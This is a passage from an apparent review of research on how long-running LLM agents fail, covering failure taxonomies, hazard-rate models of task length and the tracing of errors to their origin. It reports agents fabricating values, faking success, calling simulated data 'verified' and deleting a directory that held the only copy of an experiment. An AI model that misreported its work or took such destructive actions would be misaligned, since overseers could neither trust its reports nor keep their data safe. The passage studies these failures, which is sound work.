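- Response failures include losing part of the conversation, giving the answer in the wrong format and running out of turns.

The reviewers agreed on the three headings before they worked out the causes, so the study shows that they could place 104 failures under those headings, not that failures fall into these groups naturally.

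Running out of turns is an odd thing to list as a cause, because an earlier fault can use up the turns. In one example, an agent looked up a column in a data table and got an error because the column's name contained an extra space. It then tried to fetch the whole row, got an empty result and kept looping until it reached the limit. The reviewers classified this as a response generation failure, although it began with the extra space and the agent's failure to diagnose it. Treating the limit as the cause would suggest raising it, which may help little. When Lu and colleagues varied the limit for one of the frameworks, success rose quickly between three and ten rounds but hardly at all after that.

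In a larger study, *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) had agents build whole programs from the written requirements of 50 real Python projects, then checked which requirements the finished code met. They traced 1,000 unmet requirements to a cause, using labels that a language model proposed and people corrected. They attributed 55.8% to planning, 38.6% to execution and 5.7% to the agent's inadequate checking of its own work. In most planning failures, the agent had overlooked a requirement (27.9% of all cases) or misunderstood it (22.2%).

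Zeng and colleagues say that only 5.6% of failures came from limits in the model's core ability. Their table gives 3.2% for that category and 5.6% for flawed design decisions, so they may have copied the wrong figure. Both numbers are small, which supports the idea that better planning would help more than a more capable model. But another 21% of the unmet requirements failed because they depended on another feature that the agent had got wrong. The table puts these cases under execution, but the original mistake could have been of any kind.

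The 55.8% doesn't confirm HORIZON's planning share, which is also a little over half, because the two numbers measure different things. Zeng and colleagues count unmet requirements, many of which can come from a single run, while HORIZON counts failed runs. Zeng and colleagues also treat faulty implementation as an execution problem, while HORIZON would count much of it as planning.

### MAST and the 27-paper synthesis

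When several agents work together, their interactions can also fail. The best-known list of multi-agent failures is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It sorts fourteen failure modes into three groups: problems in how the system specifies its task and roles, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify the work. The first and third groups have close counterparts among single agents, which can also misread a specification or skip a check, but misalignment between agents requires at least two of them.

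Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) argue in *Beyond the Leaderboard* that even these coordination problems are old. Researchers studied how independent programs communicate and negotiate decades before language models existed. They say the problems now arise differently because designers assign roles in ordinary language and rarely verify the communication rules formally. This supports the claim that the kinds of fault are familiar, though the protections may still need rebuilding.

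The same paper brings together 27 studies covering 19 benchmarks. Its writers listed more than sixty categories of failure that those studies had named, then merged them into six clusters:

1. wrong tool calls and arguments;
2. failures of planning, especially when a plan has to satisfy several constraints at once;
3. decline over long tasks as context accumulates;
4. poor coordination between agents;
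5. safety and security failures;
6. invalid measurements.

The last cluster concerns faulty benchmarks and so isn't a kind of agent failure at all.

Failures on long tasks form a separate cluster here. Albayaydh and colleagues describe context accumulation as a bottleneck distinct from both planning and tool use. A supporter of the decomposition view can classify it as a memory fault, which is already on their list of known faults. But planning, tool use and execution are then not enough categories, and the safety cluster needs one as well.

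Albayaydh and colleagues are somewhat reassured that unrelated teams arrived at overlapping categories, but overlap is weaker evidence when the categories are loose. For instance, they match MAST's three groups to their own clusters for coordination and measurement validity, but an agent that skips a check on its work is a different problem from a benchmark with faulty tests. The teams also read one another's work. Zeng and colleagues cite the MAST paper as a model for their categories, and Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) drew on it for theirs in *Diagnosing with Insights*. Albayaydh and colleagues call their work a narrative synthesis rather than a systematic review and accept that another team might have drawn the boundaries differently.

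### One failure, many labels

An agent that repeats a failing step until a limit stops it can be classified in several ways. Wang, Bai and colleagues use a case like this to illustrate history error accumulation, yet they call the endless loop between two OpenClaw agents a planning error. For Lu and colleagues, it could be a planning failure, because the agent didn't learn from its mistakes, or a response failure, because it ran out of turns. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, counts reaching the limit as an execution-level failure. Bi and colleagues list loops under control flow, and *Sentry* (2026), which deals with recovery from failures, has a heading called "progress". The case of the office agent that sent 81 waiting messages could therefore count as a planning, execution or memory failure, depending on the classification used.

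Labels can also overlap within one list. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) examines a taxonomy called TRAIL, which has "goal deviation" under planning and "instruction non-compliance" under reasoning, though the two definitions describe the same thing. In one run, a model skipped a search it was supposed to make and answered from its own knowledge. This step received both labels, so it would be counted as one planning error and one reasoning error.

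Overlap between failure types also affects the headline shares. Wang, Bai and colleagues say that a run can show several of their failure types at once, but their shares add up to 100%, so each failed run seems to count only once. Zeng and colleagues attribute just 1.9% of unmet requirements to forgetting, but they also suggest that a single agent does worse because it gets absorbed in fixing small bugs and neglects its larger goals. A requirement dropped in this way could look like one the agent overlooked while planning, so some of the 27.9% classed as omission may really be forgetting.

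Annotators agree more when the categories are few and broad. *Sentry* has three categories, and its two annotators reached kappas of 0.82 to 0.89. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) condenses MAST's fourteen modes into four categories, and three annotators choosing the main one reached 0.62. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had two language models classify the same mistakes. The models reached 0.66 when they chose among ten families, but only 0.30 when they chose among 88 detailed categories. People can agree that an agent has stopped making progress, but they agree less about why, which is what an engineer needs to know to fix it.

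Agreement is also weak evidence that a label is right. To test accuracy, Bi and colleagues planted faults in successful runs, so the true cause of each failure was known. The best plain language-model judge, GPT-5.1, was correct about 18% of the time. Their own tool, which first turns the run into a structured graph, scored between 28% and 54%. They say plain judges tend to confuse symptoms with causes. The HORIZON judge's 0.84 agreement with a person is compatible with this result, because the person may also have picked the symptom.

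Wang, Wen and colleagues also complain that failure labels generally record a symptom rather than the point where the error entered. To separate the two, Rahman and colleagues had people mark the mistakes in 2,518 runs on coding, computer use and science, then had a model decide whether each was a fresh error or the result of an earlier one. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but most of them resulted from earlier errors. The errors that started a failure were mainly in reasoning and planning. This supports the decomposition view better than a simple count of labels would, though two models agreed only moderately on which mistakes were fresh (a kappa of 0.64).

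### What a list must do to count as a reduction

Every failure that Wang, Bai and colleagues annotated fitted one of their seven categories, which they treat as a sign that the categories are valid. But the categories are so broad that it would be hard to invent a failure that didn't fit. A failure is an environment error if the surroundings changed, and otherwise the agent must have misunderstood the request, assumed something false, chosen the wrong action or lost track of something. The categories would fit the failures of a human office just as well, and they would fit agents' failures equally well whether or not agents needed new assurance machinery.

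A list of fault types shows that the failures of long runs reduce to known faults only if people can use it to predict failures its makers haven't yet seen and to find a remedy that works.

To predict failures, researchers must fix their list of categories before they read the runs and leave room for failures that don't fit. Rahman and colleagues fixed their list of 88 categories before any model classified the mistakes, but they had drafted it partly from an initial reading of failed runs. Ten categories never occurred, which suggests that they hadn't simply tailored the list to the data. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) leaves room for misfits by instructing its model annotator to mark a failure as "unmapped" rather than force it into a category. Even so, predicting that a mistake will be one of 88 kinds rules out little. A stronger prediction would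 use an agent's rate of planning mistakes on short tasks to forecast how often it will fail on long ones.

Existing lists of agent failures have missed a common one. In a public collection of failed runs, Wang, Wen and colleagues found that 45% of the hand-crafted cases ended when the model provider's content filter caused a crash. The harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Neither lists of symptoms nor labels for the responsible agent had a category for this. Programs that carry on after a crash are a very old kind of software fault, so the decomposition view can easily include this failure. But someone had to find it first, and improving the agent's planning would not have revealed it.

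Lists of failed runs also leave out harmful runs that pass. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The benchmark scored the task as solved, so a study that starts by collecting failures would not include this run.

A fault label can be tested by applying the matching remedy. Suppose 100 runs fail and reviewers blame planning for 55 of them. A team could give the agent a correct plan in all 100 cases and run them again. If 40 of the 55 now succeed but only 5 of the other 45 do, the label reflects a real difference between the failures. If about half of each group succeeds, the plan helps, but the label doesn't help the team decide where to use it. The team would also have to rerun the tasks without the plan, because agents vary between attempts and trying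 again would appear to fix many failures, whatever their cause. When Zeng and colleagues ran their best workflow three times, all three runs met the same 796 requirements, but another 526 were met by only one run.

Most of the studies do not run this test. Wang, Bai and colleagues recommend better planning, checks on plans during execution and stronger memory. Lu and colleagues recommend learning from feedback and stopping early when an agent repeats itself. Neither team tested its recommendations.

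Zeng and colleagues compared three arrangements of agents and found that adding one to plan the work lowered performance. A single agent met 45.7% of requirements on average, and a developer agent followed by a tester met 49.5%. Adding a designer to write a plan for those two reduced the figure to 27.7%. The team suspects that the developer trusted the plan over the original requirements and repeated its mistakes. The designer may also have inflated the share of failures blamed on planning, since the sample of 1,000 unmet requirements came from all three arrangements. If each arrangement's share of the sample was proportional to its failures, about 42% of the sample came from the one with the designer.

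This result shows that you can know a fault's category without knowing how to fix the fault. The planning label could still be correct, because the planner was bad and a better one might have helped.

A familiar remedy worked in at least one case. TravelPlanner, a 2024 benchmark, asks agents for travel itineraries that satisfy many constraints at once, and GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan only 0.6% of the time. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, later reasoning models reached about 10%, and adding external programs that check the plan against formal rules raised the best result to about 65%. Classifying these errors as constraint failures led to a remedy from classical planning. The remedy depended on constraints that a program could check, such as a budget or a date, and about a third of the plans still failed.

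## Does length itself cause failures that step-by-step error does not explain?

If long runs fail only because they contain more steps, an engineer can predict how often they fail from the agent's error rate on short tasks. The main remedy is then to lower that rate, as the decomposition view would predict. But if each step becomes riskier as a run goes on, short tests underestimate how often long runs fail, and a company needs evidence from whole runs, as the separate-layer view holds. Chen and colleagues list whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks as one of the field's open problems.

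### Independent steps and half-lives

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the run. Its chance of completing *n* steps is *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, a run of 100 steps succeeds 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. The longest run that the agent completes at least half the time is about ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains in step accuracy can greatly increase the length of the runs an agent can complete.

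Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed a continuous version in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). It uses the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next minute given no failure so far. If the hazard rate has a constant value *λ*, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

*S*(*t*) = e^(−*λt*).

As in METR's time horizons, the minutes measure how long a skilled human would take, not the agent. The 50% horizon is ln(2)/*λ* = 0.693/*λ*, which is like a radioactive half-life. The 80% horizon is ln(1/0.8)/*λ* = 0.223/*λ*. Dividing the 80% horizon by the 50% horizon cancels *λ*, so every agent with a constant hazard should have an 80% horizon 0.32 times as long as its 50% horizon.

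Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own, which has an extra parameter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, and he considered the difference from the predicted 0.32 to be within the noise. He took the fit as a hint that tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. This is consistent with the decomposition view, because in this model long tasks fail more often only because they have more steps. An agent that cut its error rate from 1% to 0.1% per step would complete 90% of its 100-step runs instead of 37%.

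### The 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5

METR's figures for a later model fit a constant hazard much worse. On its older task suite, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes. Under a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would be 0.32 × 289 ≈ 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons of other models are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, where a constant hazard would make them about three times shorter.

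A Weibull curve, a standard tool for modelling lifetimes, allows the hazard to change with length:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*κ*).

Here *s* sets the scale and *κ* the shape. The hazard is constant if *κ* is 1, rises with length if *κ* is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. The ratio of the two horizons becomes 0.322^(1/*κ*), and matching 27/289 requires a *κ* of about 0.48. The risk per minute at minute 100 would then be about 30% of the risk at minute 10. Compared with a constant-hazard agent with the same 50% horizon, this agent would succeed less often on five-minute tasks (91% against 99%) and more often on sixteen-hour tasks (29% against 10%).

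Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Hamilton fitted Weibull curves in January 2026 and found shape parameters between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord then dropped the assumption of a constant hazard and concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". If so, an agent that has survived the first hour deserves more trust in the second, though most supporters of whole-run monitoring would expect the opposite.

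### How the curve can mislead

The curve can show a falling hazard even if the risk stays constant in every run, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a 0.1% chance of failure per minute, and half are hard, with a 2% chance. On very short tasks, the average risk is 1.05% per minute. On 100-minute tasks, the agent completes 90% of the easy ones and 14% of the hard ones, so 87% of its successes are on easy tasks. If the tasks were a minute longer, the agent would fail only about 0.35% of those it now completes. The average risk therefore appears to fall by two thirds, although the risk within each task is constant. Ord pointed out this possibility in a footnote to his original proposal.

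METR also reads both horizons from the same logistic curve, so the 27 minutes isn't a separate measurement. In terms of task length, the curve is *S*(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the slope. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), so it depends heavily on the slope. The hazard of such a curve falls at long task lengths whatever the fitted slope.

The slope also depends on how it is fitted. Zhao refitted METR's data with different weights, using only tasks a model had attempted at least twice. His slopes for Claude Opus 4.5 imply that its 80% horizon is 0.25 times its 50% horizon on the older suite and 0.18 times on the newer one. The matching Weibull shapes are about 0.81 and 0.65, much closer to a constant hazard than 0.48. Moss, whose analysis Zhao cites, found that allowing for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length changes the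 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

Zhao proves that any logistic horizon curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, or even from tasks whose hazards all rise. Measuring the same curve more precisely would therefore not show that agents become more reliable as they go.

### Running the same task twice

Repeated attempts at the same task provide information that the horizon curve lacks. If a task has a constant hazard *λ*, one run succeeds with probability e^(−*λt*), and two independent runs both succeed with probability e^(−2*λt*), which is also the chance of one success on a task twice as long. Since this holds for easy and hard tasks alike, it also holds for their average. If hazards are constant, an agent's horizon for two successes in a row should therefore be exactly half its ordinary horizon. The horizon shrinks by less than half if the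 hazard rises during a task, because a smaller increase in length then doubles the total risk, and by more than half if the hazard falls.

Zhao measures this shrinkage in halvings, so a constant hazard gives a value of 1 and a rising hazard gives a lower value. His estimates for the five leading models in METR's older data range from 0.24 to 0.45, and every 95% interval is below 1. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 0.45, with an interval from about 0.2 to 0.8. Repeated runs therefore suggest a rising hazard for this model, although its published horizons suggested a falling one.

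He also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, who found that the horizon for four successes in a row is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for one, whereas constant hazards would make it four times shorter. Both analyses use the same METR data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The result depends on several assumptions. If runs launched together share a faulty server, they fail together, which would make the hazard seem to rise. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis with pairs of runs from different batches, and all five intervals stayed below 1. In METR's newer data, nine of ten leading models had intervals below 1, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed a human doing.

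A more basic assumption is that a four-hour task is like a two-hour task that continues for two more hours. But a four-hour task may require an idea that no two-hour task requires, which would make it harder from the start, regardless of how long the run lasts. Zhao accepts that METR's data fit this explanation as well as the explanation that errors compound. His analysis weakens the claim that long runs become more reliable, but it doesn't establish that length causes failures.

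### Two ways to reach 37%

Final scores don't show whether an agent's error rate stayed constant or rose during a task, even when every task is equally hard. Suppose two agents attempt the same 100-step task, and any error makes them fail. One has a 1% chance of error at every step. The other's chance of error rises evenly from 0.1% at the first step to 1.9% at the last, perhaps because its context fills with clutter.

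| Still free of errors after | Constant 1% | Rising from 0.1% to 1.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 78% | 92% |
| 50 steps | 61% | 76% |
| 75 steps | 47% | 56% |
| 100 steps | 37% | 37% |

Someone who sees only the final success rate can't tell the two agents apart. An agent whose chance of error per step fell from 1.9% to 0.1% would also succeed 37% of the time, but it would reach the halfway point without an error only 48% of the time.

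If a team tests both agents on 50-step tasks and squares each success rate to forecast 100 steps, the forecast will be 37% for the first agent, which is right, and 58% for the second, which is far too high. Splitting the job into two fresh 50-step runs would not help the first agent, whose error rate is constant, but it would raise the second's success rate from 37% to 58%, provided that the fresh start also resets its error rate and the handover goes smoothly. To tell the agents apart, someone has to check the work at intermediate steps, which is easy in an artificial task and often hard in a real one.

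### Errors that breed errors

Sinha and colleagues built a task where they could check every step. They gave a model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model did not have to plan or use outside knowledge. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

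Nearly all the models tested got the first step right almost every time. But even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation grew, which a constant error rate can't explain.

To find the cause, the team rewrote the models' earlier answers. Even with a correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so a long context did some harm by itself. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the team planted more wrong answers in the history. They call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model is more likely to make a mistake when its context contains its own earlier mistakes. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history but still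 got worse with a faulty one.

This is the clearest evidence that earlier events in a run can make it riskier. The team changed only the history, so differences in difficulty can't explain the result. A test that starts each step from a clean state would miss the effect, which supports testing whole runs.

The same experiments favour the decomposition view on the remedy. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering stayed equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in their history was wrong. For models without this reasoning, keeping only the most recent turns in the context also helped substantially. Prompting models to recheck their earlier work was less useful. It helped some in early turns, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and some made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Adding reasoning changes the model and shortening the history changes the harness,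 and neither requires a separate layer of assurance.

It is less clear how much of this applies to real work. Dropping old turns is harmless when the agent only has to remember a running total, but an agent midway through a database migration may need a decision it made two hundred turns ago. Sinha and colleagues also read other researchers' notes on failed runs and estimated that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household chores) resembled self-conditioning. They warn that such judgments are subjective. The office agent that sent 81 waiting messages would probably count, since its own earlier messages soon made up much of its record, but the log can't show that they caused the later ones.

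### The sharp drop in HORIZON

Wang, Bai and colleagues report a different sign that length matters. In their HORIZON benchmark, success rates stayed steady or fell slowly as tasks first got longer, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early for web tasks and later for operating-system and database tasks. Robot tasks got much harder with even a small extension. They attribute the pattern partly to small errors that compound over dependent steps.

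A constant error rate per step does not produce this shape. The curve *pⁿ* falls fastest at the beginning and flattens out later, so a plateau followed by a steep fall suggests that later steps carry more risk. A constant error rate also makes the robot results hard to explain. The team describes a robot agent that may move a single cube reliably yet fail completely when a task requires three steps in a row. If it succeeded at each step 95% of the time, it should complete 86% of three-step tasks.

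But later steps may be riskier for reasons other than the length of the run. The curves plot success against the level of extension, not the number of actions, and a level can add one permission check or a whole new web task. The added steps may also be harder than the original ones, as placing a third block on a stack is harder than placing the first. The web and operating-system tasks were extended from tasks that GPT-5-mini could already do, which keeps success high at the lowest levels. A context window that overflows at a certain point would also cause a sudden drop in success, and that is an ordinary memory fault.

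The longer web tasks are several independent tasks joined together, so success rates on the separate tasks provide a baseline. An agent that completes each of three tasks 80% of the time should complete all three 51% of the time. A much lower result would show that joining the tasks caused additional failures, but not whether they came from a crowded context, the agent's earlier errors or switching between tasks.

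### Successes and failures on the same task

Comparing runs by the same model on the same task removes differences in difficulty, but it is possible only where some runs succeed and others fail. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark built from scientific software, that happened within three attempts for 28% of model-task pairs. Gemini's outcome varied on 33 of 85 tasks, but Astra's on only eight.

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, studied 22 models that each attempted 108 office and software tasks three times. Of the 2,286 model-task pairs with all three runs, 65% always failed, 12.5% always succeeded and 22.5% had mixed results. Lee measured how closely the tools used in each run matched those used in more than half of the successful runs of the same task by other model families. In the mixed pairs, successful runs matched slightly better than failed ones, by 0.06 on a scale from 0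 to 1.

The gap was not statistically detectable halfway through the runs and became clear only near the end. Lee also found that after a call to a tool outside the usual set, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. He concludes that failures come from a gradual drift that reinforces itself. Using a statistical model, he estimates that restarting the third of runs that had strayed furthest would raise their success rate by 8.8 points, but he did not restart any runs.

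Lee's interpretation is stronger than his evidence. Unusual calls may cluster because a side job, such as looking something up in a browser, takes several calls. They also cluster in successful runs, by 20.7 points compared with 24.7 in failed ones. A run may also miss the last tools on the list because it has already failed, in which case the failure caused the drift. Lee accepts that some unmeasured feature of a run could cause both. He also found that the link between straying and failing was stronger on shorter tasks. Longer tasks may give an agent more room to recover, so length could help an agent as well as harm it.

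Other researchers have tried to predict from an unfinished run whether it will fail. They usually report a score called AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk than a randomly chosen successful one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a predictor can score high without using any information about the run. In its example, an agent solves one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that rates every attempt at the harder task as riskier scores 0.90 over the 20 runs, although it doesn't separate failed from successful attempts at either task.

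On a collection of about 80,000 coding runs, a predictor that used only each model's past failure rate on each task scored 0.945. When the team compared only runs by the same model on the same task, a predictor that read the run scored 0.52 after two turns, 0.60 after ten and 0.65 after twenty. Those runs came from Llama-3 models, which are old and comparatively weak. With a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the score stayed at about 0.5 through all twenty turns. In a third collection, which covered 17 models, the more capable models' failures were generally harder to predict.

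The rise from 0.52 to 0.65 could reflect errors building up, but a constant error rate would also produce a rise. If each step has a 1% chance of a fatal error, only 15% of the runs that fail within 100 steps have gone wrong by step 10, compared with 62% by step 50, so there is more to detect later in the run. Lee's late gap could have the same explanation.

For the separate-layer view, these results limit what a monitor can detect early in a run, because most runs that will eventually fail may not have gone wrong yet. A monitor that checks for past errors has more to find as the run continues, whether or not those errors make new ones more likely.

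## Where do errors enter a failed run, and which controls would have caught them?

To decide where to put a check, an engineer has to trace the failure from the step where it began to the step where it showed, and ask what could have interrupted it in between. A label such as "planning error" doesn't include this information. Wang, Wen and colleagues at Villanova University traced 95 failed runs in this way, using the same method they applied to the agent that renamed its own account.

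### How the team traced each failure

Of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, 88 came from Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) published with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* The agents in Who&When answer questions that require searching the web or reading files. Of the 88 runs, 29 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team in which an orchestrator directs a web surfer, a file reader, a coder and a terminal operator. The other 59 came from teams assembled by a program called CaptainAgent, which builds a new team for each question. The remaining seven of the 95 runs came from the collection behind the MAST taxonomy.

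For each run, the annotator filled in a 38-field record. It identifies the earliest fault that contributed to the failure and lists the steps that reused the resulting error. It also shows whether anything in the log contradicted the error before the failure became apparent, whether anyone flagged a problem, and whether the response removed the error. Finally, it lists the controls that could have detected the error and acted on it.

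Anthropic's Claude, a language model, annotated the logs, with a separate copy reading each one in full. No human repeated the work, so we don't know how closely a person would agree with it. Even people find this kind of annotation hard. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three experienced annotators reached an agreement of 0.64, on a scale like kappa's, about the step where a multi-agent failure began.

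### Early faults and late symptoms

In the Who&When runs, the median fault entered 18% of the way through. The failure typically appeared 5.5 steps later, after another 67% of the run had passed. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the original faults were wrong decisions by an agent that had enough information. Another 26% were fabrications, in which an agent stated something it had never looked up or gave a tool a made-up value, such as a placeholder instead of a real access key. Misread or ignored observations made up 11%. The rest were faulty handoffs between agents, interface faults, defective instructions and one fault in the environment.

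The errors appear early partly because the annotator had to pick the earliest fault that mattered. Most of these runs were also short. CaptainAgent runs last at most ten steps, so 18% of the way through is the first or second step. The team also left out seven logs because they were too long to read in one pass, which makes the finding weaker evidence about long-running agents.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the errors that decided failed runs tended to come early. The study covered 1,794 runs, 1,184 of them failures, on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The runs combined seven models with three harnesses. The team marked three points in each failure. The median was step 7 for the error that decided the outcome, about step 12 for the point after which the agent never got back on course, and about step 16 for the first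 visible sign of trouble, in runs with a median length of 27 steps.

In one run, an agent tried to move into a project's folder at its second step. The command failed without any output, which the agent took as success. It then built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first error message came at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work and the version-control program reported that the folder wasn't in a repository. Printing the current folder at step 3 would have exposed the mistake.

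Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of the decisive errors to misuse of information that the agent already had or could easily have checked. The largest single cause, at 30.7%, was acting on an unverified assumption. Lack of knowledge or skill caused 32.8% of the errors, and obstacles in the environment caused 9.4%. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that most faults are bad decisions, fabrications and misreadings.

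The two studies differ, however, on how often fabrication starts a failure. In Wang and colleagues' runs, it often does. Zhao and colleagues found agents faking success in 26% of failed runs, but 84% of these fabrications began at or after the point of no return. The kind of system may explain the difference. Fabrication was the original fault in 39% of CaptainAgent runs but only 7% of Magentic-One runs, so failures that start this way may be more typical of CaptainAgent than of agents in general.

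A language model drafted the labels for the Terminal-Bench failures, and two people then checked and finalised every one. Their agreement was high (a kappa of 0.83 for causes and at least 0.94 for the three time points), but two reviewers who start from the same draft will tend to agree even where it is wrong.

### Can anyone name the step where a run was lost?

The Who&When collection's human labels for the decisive mistake provide a partial check on Claude's work. Claude chose the same step as the human label in 40 of 88 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. An earlier choice can be consistent with the human label, since a false assumption may enter a plan several steps before an agent acts on it.

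The human labels are uncertain too. The three experts who made them were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first choices and settled these by discussion. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which uses the same two agent systems, argues that annotators can reasonably disagree about which step caused the failure because they have different ideas of how the agents should have solved the task.

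Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used an experiment rather than judgment to locate errors. They took 47 failed runs by a coding agent on real software bugs, restored the exact state after a given step, and let the agent continue many times from there, for a total of 15,576 continuations. The share of continuations that succeed estimates the agent's chance of success from that point. If the share falls from 60% after step 8 to 10% after step 9, the agent lost most of its chance at step 9.

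The largest drop came a median of 28% of the way through the run, which supports the claim that failures start early. It usually happened at an unremarkable step, such as reading a file, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. The agent had typically adopted a wrong diagnosis before it changed anything.

The same experiment casts doubt on labels that mark where a run went wrong. Shen and colleagues asked four OpenAI models to find the first mistake in each run. At about two thirds of the steps the models chose, the agent's chance of success did not drop. Only 7 of 188 answers identified the step with the largest drop. A Claude model that followed a human annotation procedure did no better, with no drop at 9 of the 12 labelled steps tested. There was also no drop at 5 of 10 steps labelled by a human annotator.

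Wang and colleagues used a different protocol, so these error rates don't transfer directly. Their overall finding that faults enter early is still more reliable than any individual origin they report. Some runs may not have a single origin. In 30 of Shen and colleagues' 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the loss. This matters for choosing controls because Wang and colleagues judged each control by whether it could reach one particular fault. They also recorded a second, independent fault in a sizeable minority of runs (34 in one passage of the paper and 26 in another), and fixing the first fault might not have saved those runs.

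### Evidence that nobody used

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the failure showed. In 32 of these, the evidence was already there when the error entered the run. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven of the 68 runs. In 41, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier, for example, noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. The study's headline figure, that agents ignored the available evidence 88% of the time, combines the 41 and the 19 (60 of 68 runs).

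The sample contains only failed runs, so the 88% doesn't measure how often agents in general ignore evidence. Agents that notice a contradiction and correct themselves often succeed, and the sample excludes those successful runs.

Zhao and colleagues also studied successful runs. Visible error signals were about equally common in both groups, appearing in 74% of successes and 72% of failures. Where signals appeared, agents responded to at least one in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed ones. The real gap may be smaller, because the team counted responses only up to the point of no return, which successful runs never reach. Even so, the comparison suggests that whether agents respond to error signals matters more than whether the signals appear.

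This is an ordinary fault in one sense, since people also overlook things they have read. But the contradicting observation may be twenty steps old, so a check can catch the fault only if it has access to the run's history or the real state of the environment.

### Detecting an error and removing it

A problem was clearly flagged in 29 of the 95 runs (31%). The agent that made the error or its orchestrator raised the flag in 17 of these runs, a tool or verifier in nine, and another agent in three. Some response followed in 34 runs, five more than had a clear flag. Four of the responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it.

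In Magentic-One, for example, the orchestrator used a progress ledger that often detected loops. It then wrote a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false assumption that had caused the loop, and the agents soon got stuck again in a slightly different way.

The sample again partly explains why there were no successful repairs, since a fully repaired run would probably have succeeded. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, and failed ones took twelve. In failed runs, repairing the wrong problem wasted the most steps after the point of no return, accounting for 39% of all wasted steps.

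Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show how much removal matters. At each step a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. A clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good and a chance *r* of becoming clean again. If *c* and *x* are the shares of clean and contaminated runs, the shares after one more step are

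*c*′ = 0.97*c* + *rx*  and  *x*′ = 0.03*c* + (0.95 − *r*)*x*.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, about 11% of runs have avoided permanent failure after 100 steps if there is no recovery (*r* = 0). With a 25% chance of recovery at each step, about 64% have. To reach 64% without recovery, the agent's error rate would have to fall from 3% to about 0.6% per step. Recovering from errors can therefore help as much as making them five times rarer. An alarm that leaves *r* at zero has no benefit in this example.

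Detecting errors in time is also difficult. Zhao and colleagues gave a language model the beginnings of 600 runs and asked whether each had already passed the point of no return. The model's alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the lost runs when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the task's requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before the point of no return. Knowing the requirements helped most with errors that are invisible without them, such as ignored requirements, for which the detection rate rose from 3% to 22%.

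### When the harness answers for the agents

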